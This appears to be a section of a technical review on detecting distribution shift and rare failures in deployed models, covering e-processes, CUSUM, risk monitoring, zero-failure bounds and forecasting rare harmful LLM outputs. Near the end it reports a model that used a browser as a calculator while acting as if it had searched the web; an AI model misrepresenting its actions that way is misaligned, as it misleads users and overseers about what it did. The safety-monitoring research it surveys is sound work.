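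*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) measures shifts in questions about images, using 1,000 examples from each dataset. On question embeddings from a fine-tuned model, the MMD scores, multiplied by 10,000, were 20.02 for the original data, 20.10 for rephrased questions and 23.18 for VizWiz, a very different dataset of questions from blind people. Even without a shift, the simplest MMD estimator gives about 20 for samples of this size when most pairs of inputs have a similarity near zero. Rephrasing raised the score by only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

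For language models, Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. Their main measure, MAUVE, groups embeddings into clusters and compares how the two samples spread over them. Values near 1 indicate similar samples. They also fine-tuned models on one group of prompts and compared their answers with those of models trained on data that matched the new prompts:

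| Difference between the samples | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the matched model |
|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | about 87% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts clearly differ between these groups, but the size of the measured shift is a poor guide to how much it harms the models' performance. User groups differed less than time periods by this measure, yet the models lost about twice as many comparisons when the user group changed. The result for location may partly reflect language. The study was meant to include only English prompts, but an example from Paris is in French. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the study couldn't reliably detect changes in types of prompt much rarer than about 3 in 1,000.

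Leong ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the scores of four safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model. The tests detected 86.8% of the simulated shifts, not counting runs where the same test gave a false alarm on unchanged data. But the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were benign, so the scores should differ widely if the classifiers work at all. The tests also used windows of only 100 or 200 prompts, which would often contain no examples of a rare new kind of prompt.

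## Monitoring over time: false alarms and delay

A deployed system keeps receiving inputs, so its users usually test for shift more than once. If they run an independent test on each day's inputs at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the average number of false alarms is 1.5.

This figure doesn't apply to tests on a moving window, because consecutive windows share most of their data. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) reports that such detectors can have false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the one implied by a single test's threshold. Users of these detectors don't know the true rate, and they lose power to detect shifts.

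Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test at the 10% level. Its false-alarm rate was correct for a single look at the data but quickly rose above 10% with continuous monitoring.

A Bonferroni correction can cover an unlimited number of tests if their significance levels shrink fast enough. For an overall level of 5%, test number i can run at 0.05 × 6/(π²i²), since these levels add up to 5%. But the thirtieth test then runs at 0.003%, and it doesn't use the evidence from earlier tests.

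### Evidence that users can check at any time

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A user who raises an alarm only when it reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however often they check.

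Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, and we know that a rare region has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. The region should receive one input a day. To look for a doubling, we multiply the evidence each day by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that day's count X at a rate of two a day, divided by its probability at one a day:

$$L=\frac{e^{-2}\,2^X/X!}{e^{-1}/X!}=\frac{2^X}{e}.$$

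A day with no inputs from the region multiplies the evidence by 0.37, and a day with three multiplies it by 2.9. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1.

If the rate has doubled, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39 a day. Reaching 100 therefore takes about ln 100/0.39, or 12 days. The wait varies widely, with a standard deviation of roughly nine days. The table gives the average wait for other changes, using the likelihood ratio for the correct new rate:

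| New rate per day | Growth in log evidence per day | Days to reach 100 | Days to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 43 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1 | 2 |

Nobody knows the new rate in advance. A ratio built for a doubling still works if the rate triples, but if the rate rises to only 1.4 a day, the evidence shrinks on average. One remedy is to average several e-processes built for different rates, which gives another valid e-process. With ten of them, the one for a doubling has to reach 1,000 to bring the average to 100 on its own, which adds about six days to the delay.

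### Restarting the evidence

An e-process shrinks while nothing has changed, so it takes longer to detect a change if it has already been running for a long time. In the example, its logarithm falls by about 0.31 a day before the change. If a doubling occurred after 100 such days, the e-process would take about 79 days to return to 1 and another 12 to reach 100.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) procedure avoids this by never carrying forward evidence below 1:

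$$M_t=L_t\cdot\max\{M_{t-1},\,1\}.$$

When we know the distributions before and after the change, no procedure with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) gives this delay as approximately the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth in log evidence, as calculated above.

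Restarting weakens the guarantee. With a threshold of 100 and daily updates, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days, but one will almost certainly happen eventually. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove this lower bound on the average time for restarted e-processes in general, including cases where the distribution before the change is only partly known.

Shin and colleagues also show how to keep the lifetime false-alarm probability below α by giving each restart an initial weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the restart on day j has weight 6/(π²j²), a doubling on day 1,000 takes about 49 days to detect instead of 12.

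After an alarm, the user has to decide what to compare new inputs with. Keeping the old reference would soon bring another alarm for the same shift. Using recent inputs as the new reference avoids that, but the new sample may contain few rare inputs, and if the shift was harmful, the monitor would no longer flag it. The false-alarm guarantee also starts over each time monitoring restarts, so a guarantee over the monitor's whole lifetime requires a smaller α for each new period.

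### Conformal martingales

The likelihood ratio requires a known reference rate. A *conformal martingale* needs only a score for how typical each input is. It works as follows:

1. Rank the newest input's score among all scores so far, and express the rank as a p-value between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
2. Bet against the p-values being uniform, for example by multiplying the evidence by more than 1 when the p-value is small and by less than 1 when it is large.
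3. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α.

If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the p-values are independent and uniform, so no betting strategy can make the evidence grow on average.

The method compares the stream with its own past, so it cannot detect a shift that was present from the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a harmful change in class proportions after only 100 reference inputs, and the method missed it in most of 50 runs. Gradual drift was also hard to detect. Evidence of a shift can rise and then fall once shifted inputs make up most of the history.

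*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) builds a different martingale for robots with cameras. Each new input is paired with a held-back reference input, and a neural network guesses which is newer. Without a shift, every guess is right with probability one half. A right guess multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so 13 right guesses in a row are enough to raise it past 100.

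These bets suit changes that affect most inputs, because the evidence grows on average only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. In the earlier example of a new source that supplies 1% of inputs, the network's accuracy can't exceed 50.5%. Smaller bets would eventually detect the source, but the evidence would take about 92,000 inputs to reach 100.

### Short and long windows

Many monitors keep only a recent window of data, which limits how much evidence can accumulate. Suppose a monitor uses only one day's count to calculate the likelihood ratio for a doubling from one input a day to two. The ratio reaches 100 only if the region receives at least nine inputs that day. Even after the rate has doubled, that happens about once every 11 years. A lower threshold shortens the delay but allows more false alarms.

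The problem is worse if the reference moves too. If we compare each ten-day window with the previous one, a doubling of the rate affects at most two comparisons. When the change falls exactly between windows, the expected counts are 10 and 20, and the two-sample count test described earlier detects it 25% of the time. In later comparisons, both windows have the doubled rate, so the monitor may never detect the change.

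A long window accumulates more evidence but reacts slowly to a sudden large change, because old counts dilute the new ones. The table compares three methods, each with an average of at least 1,000 days to a false alarm. The one-day count has to reach 6, the 100-day total has to reach 133, and the CUSUM threshold is 1,000:

| Method | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if it rises fivefold |
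|---|---|---|
| Count for one day | 60 days | 3 days |
| Total for the last 100 days | about 33 days | about 8 days |
| CUSUM built for a doubling | about 18 days | about 3 days |

The CUSUM procedure does well in both cases because it keeps old counts only as long as they support a change, instead of using a fixed window.

Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change. Xie and colleagues note that a standard method, which searches a window for the most likely time and type of change, needs a window at least as long as the detection delay. Their procedure uses a window only to estimate the new distribution and accumulates the evidence separately, so the window can be much shorter.

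### Two monitoring studies from 2026

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on income. Each day's batch contained 50 to 500 people, drawn from the reference data, and each setting ran with five random seeds. In separate runs, Singh gradually raised everyone's age by 5 to 20 years over ten days. The detectors included Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, MMD, another kernel method called LSDD, and a classifier trained to separate each batch from the reference. The results for batches of 200 were:

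| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30 | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Drift days with an alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the population stability index gave false alarms on 29 or 30 days for batches of 100 or fewer, but on 1.6 days for batches of 200. This fits Ba's objection that fixed cut-offs don't account for sample size.

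The other false-alarm figures are harder to trust. Across all batch sizes, MMD raised 9 alarms in 1,500 daily tests without drift, although a test at the 5% level should raise about 75. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised 11. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The study therefore doesn't reliably show how often correctly calibrated 5% tests would raise false alarms. It also provides no evidence about rare inputs, because the simulated drift affected everyone.

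*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a monitor that also identifies the kind of change. *Virtual drift* changes the inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct answers, while *real drift* changes that relation and may require retraining. The monitor trains one classifier to separate recent data from the reference using inputs alone, and another using inputs and labels. If labels make the two periods easier to tell apart, the relation has changed. When the inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that the periods cannot be compared.

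In 40 simulated streams, ten of them without drift, the monitor gave no false alarms, detected every drift and identified its type correctly. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Detection took 500 to 1,650 inputs. Oda also reimplemented WATCH, a rival method based on conformal martingales. This version detected one sharp change within 34 to 51 inputs but missed three of five subtler ones.

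These results come from repeated tests that have no guarantee for continuous monitoring. A version based on e-processes has such a guarantee, with some qualifications, but took about 20% longer. When labels arrived late, they delayed the detection of real drift by exactly the same amount of time. Detecting virtual drift required no labels.

### Alarms only when risk rises

Podkopaev and Ramdas, like Kamulete, object to alarms over harmless shifts. Such alarms can lead to delays and expensive retraining. They propose raising an alarm only when the model's *risk*, meaning its average loss, increases by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss can be the error rate or any other bounded measure of performance.

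The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the reference risk and a lower bound on the deployment risk that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Experiments support the distinction between a shift in the inputs and harm to the model's performance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digit looked least harmful to a human but harmed the model's performance most. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied an income model from California to two other places whose average inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in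 South Dakota.

Luo and colleagues object that a performance measure may give a warning only after performance has dropped. For example, a bolt can loosen gradually without affecting performance until it falls out. A test on the inputs might detect the change before the failure.

Averaging over the whole deployment period can delay the warning further. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 labelled inputs, and the test tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The average since deployment passes 10% only after another 10,000 labelled inputs. Restarting the test avoids this dilution, but then the guarantee covers only the average time to a false alarm.

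A more basic limitation is that risk monitoring needs true labels. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that these are usually missing when a monitor has to decide, since a system that had them wouldn't need a model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by having a second model label most inputs. It uses a small set of true labels to correct the resulting bias, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the second model's accuracy.

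Rare failures remain difficult to detect quickly. Suppose a model's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the user can label 100 of the 10,000 inputs that arrive each day. The first labelled failure after the change arrives after ten days on average. Even if we know both rates exactly, reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 3,300 labels, or 33 days. Labelling every input would reduce this to about eight hours.

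In practice, the reference risk is also uncertain. If 1,000 labelled reference inputs contain no failures, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.3%, three times the new rate in the example. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would also classify the example's tenfold increase as harmless. A user who cares about rare failures has to assign them a much larger loss or monitor risk separately in the region where they occur, and both require many labels from that region.

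Changes in the inputs can indicate when to collect these labels. Cao proposes a monitor that starts labelling intensively when the inputs shift but bases the alarm only on the labels. This shortens the delay when a harmful change also alters the inputs. But after a harmless shift, the monitor may request a label for nearly every input.

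## What can be concluded when no shift is detected

A test that raises no alarm rules out only the changes it would probably have found. In the earlier example of a rare region with a known rate of 1 in 10,000, a test on 100,000 inputs detects a tripling of the rate 99% of the time, but a 50% increase only 18% of the time. Suppose we thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the rate had tripled. If there is no alarm, Bayes' theorem lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If we had instead given a 10% chance to a 50% increase, that chance would fall only to 8.4%.

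A report of a null result should therefore state the kind and size of change the test could find, and its power to detect that change. For an omnibus test, a user can estimate these figures by simulation, altering the reference data in a specified way, drawing many samples of n inputs, and counting how often the test raises an alarm. This power estimate applies only to that kind of alteration.

The region's count is also more informative than the absence of an alarm. In the example, any count below 19 produces no alarm, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the region's new rate is 1.7 per 10,000 if the count is 10 and 2.7 per 10,000 if it is 18. With a count of 18, the rate may well have more than doubled.

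Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, audited about 700,000 ChatGPT replies written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. Under a rule fixed in advance, this result supports the claim that any new type occurs in less than 0.00286% of replies. A type at that rate would occur 20 times on average in the audited replies, and the probability of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. The rule assumes there are at most ten new types, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most 5%.

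The rule also assumes that the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times. Williams and colleagues have only limited evidence for this, from one fairly common misbehaviour in an earlier model. If the audit needed 20 occurrences to find a type, the threshold would rise to about 0.0048%.

### From an undetected shift to a failure rate

As in the earlier example of a classifier, a shift can raise the failure rate by at most the total variation distance, ε/2. It reaches this limit only if the system always fails on the inputs that become more common and never on those that become rarer. If f(x) is the probability of failure on input x, and the shift doesn't change f, then

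$$\int f\,p-\int f\,p_0\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big(f_{\max}-f_{\min}\big)\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

If the reference failure rate was 1 in 100,000, the deployment rate could be about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher, with an undetected ε of 0.02. With 100 equally likely categories, a test at the 5% level needs about 58,000 inputs to have a 50% chance of detecting an evenly spread change of that size.

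The bound is often very pessimistic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that failures cluster. In one set of problems, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, were on problems with the fraction 2/7 in a certain place. For two other models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures in one set.

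Suppose a value like this appears in 1% of inputs and accounts for 82% of failures, and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The system then fails on 0.82% of the inputs with that value. If a shift with ε = 0.02 doubles their share, the failure rate rises to 1.8 in 10,000, while the bound is 101 in 10,000. However, Kim and colleagues also found inputs on which a model failed consistently, even when it answered by majority vote over repeated attempts. A shift towards only those inputs could bring the failure rate close to the bound.

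Either of two assumptions gives a tighter bound on how much the failure rate can rise. If the system fails at most 10% of the time on any input, the rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points when ε = 0.02. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 stays at or below 1 in 10,000. The second assumption is hard to check for rare inputs, because some can become more common and others less common without being noticed. It also requires that no new kinds of input appear.

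Neither the bound nor these refinements hold if f itself changes, for example because the correct answers have changed.

### Failures that never appeared

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a failure of probability p never occurs in n independent inputs, equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system handles n inputs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so after 100,000 inputs the rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Both bounds assume that every failure would be recognised. If the checks catch only 60% of failures, the 95% bound rises to about 5/n.

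*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, with tasks drawn independently from a stated distribution of use. After 100,000 inputs without a failure, the 3/n bound guarantees a reliability of at least 97% for the next 1,000 inputs, but only 5% for the next 100,000.

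If m reference inputs produce no failures, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 3/m + ε/2, where ε/2 accounts for the possible shift. For m = 100,000 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.003% plus 1%, so checking more reference inputs would hardly improve it. Checking 300 random deployment inputs and finding no failures gives the same 1% bound, regardless of how the distribution has changed since the reference. For a user who can label a few hundred inputs, this takes far less data than an omnibus test on 58,000.

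### Testing for closeness instead of equality

A tolerant test ignores small changes. It should raise no alarm when the L1 distance between the reference and current distributions is at most ε₁, and should raise one when the distance is at least a larger threshold, ε₂. Between the two thresholds, either answer is acceptable. A test of exact equality has no guarantee when the distributions are close but not identical, as *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out.

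Tolerance mainly changes what an alarm means. If a test has high power against every change of size ε₂, the absence of an alarm is evidence against such changes, whether or not the test is tolerant. But a tolerant test will usually raise no alarm when the distribution has changed slightly.

For K categories and a known reference, Canonne and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed is at most about

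$$n\approx\frac{\sqrt K}{\epsilon_2^2}+K\,\max\Big\{\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2},\ \Big(\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2}\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

The first term is the cost of testing exact equality, and the second is the price of tolerance. Their lower bound has the same form, with the second term divided by log K. When the reference is only a sample, the first term changes to the two-sample rate but the second stays the same. For 10,000 categories and ε₂ = 0.1, the formula gives, with constants omitted:

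| Tolerated separation ε₁ | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 260,000 |

Up to constants, a test can tolerate a shift ε₁ as large as the smaller of 1/√K and ε₂/K^(1/4) without needing more data than a test for exact equality. In the example, this limit is 0.01. The user doesn't have to specify ε₁, because the test automatically tolerates nearly as much shift as the sample size allows.

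For a particular reference, the number of samples needed depends on its bulk. The squared term has a factor of (Σ√pᵢ)² instead of K, and the other term has a factor equal to the number of categories in the bulk. If we ignore the tail, (Σ√pᵢ)² is about 4,000 for the earlier power law over 10,000 categories, compared with 10,000 when the categories are equally likely.

Allowing a tolerance is simpler for a region named in advance. If we accept any rate up to 1.2 per 10,000 in the rare-region example, the alarm threshold rises from 19 to 22. The power to detect a tripling of the rate falls only from 99% to 95%, but the power to detect a doubling falls from 62% to 36%.

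### Lower bounds on total variation

A user can also estimate how large the difference is. Michel, Näf and Meinshausen (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, calculate a lower bound that exceeds the true total variation distance with probability at most α. They score each input with a classifier trained on separate data. For a cut-off chosen in advance, the bound is the difference between the shares of each sample that score above it, minus an allowance for chance.

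In one simulation, both samples had 10,000 inputs with 12 dimensions, and 1% of the second sample came from a different source. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier found no difference (p = 0.65). At 0.7, it flagged 13 inputs from the first sample and 75 from the second (p = 0.0009). If the user had fixed the 0.7 cut-off in advance, the 95% lower bound on the distance between the two distributions would be about 0.0047, compared with a true distance of about 0.0097.

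Michel and colleagues also give a version that searches over all cut-offs and corrects for the search. It gave a positive bound in this setting, while the version with a cut-off of 0.5 gave zero. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so a bound of zero is not evidence that the distributions are equal.

Ruling out a large shift requires an upper bound on its size, which is much harder to get than a lower bound. The comb of halves, which is uniform over one half of each of many tiny cells, has a total variation distance of 1/2 from the uniform distribution, but its samples can look almost the same. On a continuous space without a smoothness assumption, any valid upper bound must therefore usually be at least 1/2, even when nothing has changed. For categorical data, a useful upper bound is possible, but a precise one takes about as much data as a very tolerant test.

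### The smallest shift that does harm

Another approach starts from the harm. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's *stability* as the smallest shift that raises its average cost R to a threshold y. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference P₀ to the changed distribution Q:

$$I_y=\inf_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0):\ \mathbb E_Q R\ge y\big\}=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb E_{P_0}e^{\lambda R}\big\}.$$

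The smallest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each input by a factor proportional to e^(λR), where λ maximises the right-hand side. This makes high-loss inputs more common. The user has to choose an unacceptable loss, which is often easier than guessing the size of a future shift.

If R is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this shift makes every failing input more common by the same factor. If r is the reference failure rate, it has an L1 separation of 2(y − r), which is also the smallest separation that can raise the failure rate to y. We can therefore set the two measures side by side. The table uses a reference failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The fourth column applies the 3/n rule, and the last gives the inputs needed for 50% power against an evenly spread change over 100 equal categories, as before:

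| Failure rate to rule out | Stability (nats) | L1 separation | Labelled deployment inputs, if none fail | Inputs for an omnibus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 300 | 58,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 | 3,000 | 6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00018 | 30,000 | 700 million |

If a test can detect only separations larger than the one in the third column, a harmful shift may go unnoticed. The second column is on a different scale. *Pinsker's inequality* states that ε is at most √(2 KL), so a small KL divergence implies a small ε, but a small ε does not imply a small KL divergence. For example, if one input in a million comes from a new source and is of a kind that the reference never produces, ε is 0.000002 but the KL divergence is infinite. Stability therefore does not account for new kinds of input, which can matter most for rare failures.

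When the loss has no upper limit, a small ε doesn't limit the harm. Moving one input in a million to a loss of ten million raises the average by 10. Stability can still be positive if the losses have a light tail, such as an exponential one. If they have a Pareto tail, stability is zero because arbitrarily small KL shifts can raise the average past any threshold.

Stability is also hard to estimate when it depends on rare, large losses. Replacing the expectation in the formula with a sample average gives the best possible convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the exponential-like tails that Namkoong and colleagues study. The error shrinks like 1/√n for thresholds up to about twice the mean, but only roughly like n^(−1/4) for a threshold at four times the mean. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated stability against failures is infinite, so a cautious user would instead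 use the upper bound of 3/n as the reference failure rate.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on rules for scheduling jobs in a queue. A neural network had the lowest average cost, 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple rule. But the simple rule was slightly more stable (0.236 compared with 0.225), and it did better when they simulated surges in demand and slower service. For a model that predicts visits to the doctor, they considered only shifts in ten variables, such as employment and health status. Limiting the shifts in this way is less pessimistic, but it assumes that the distribution of everything else, given those variables, stays the same.

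### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% of its value takes some ten million random inputs. They reduce this number by learning which inputs tend to cause failures, sampling those more often, and reweighting the results. This method, called *importance sampling*, needed up to 156 times fewer model runs. The weights depend on an assumed distribution of inputs, so the estimate is no longer valid if the actual distribution shifts away from it.

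Other methods extrapolate from inputs that have not yet caused a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that a language model gives a harmful answer to each query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a constant factor.

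For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

The straight line is based on the assumption that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, in the terms of extreme-value theory. Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study shift.

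Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate each query's harm probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling answers from a version of the model altered to be unsafe, then reweighting them. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

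This prediction worked well on unseen queries, but the test had no distribution shift. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful queries with 25 rewordings each and split the rewordings at random, so for most unseen queries, the test set contained other rewordings of the same query. A shift in wording could matter a lot, since the most harmful rewording of one query raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

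In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an artificial distribution and move step by step towards more extreme behaviour, such as very long answers. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth, four steps reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly multiplies probabilities to estimate the probability of outputs as rare as 1 in a billion, and proposes a way to score such estimates.

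Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real use. Before a release, they took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

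Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. So shifts in users' conversations mattered less here, but the comparison covers only successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues caution that old conversations may not reveal failures that arise when a new model can do new things.
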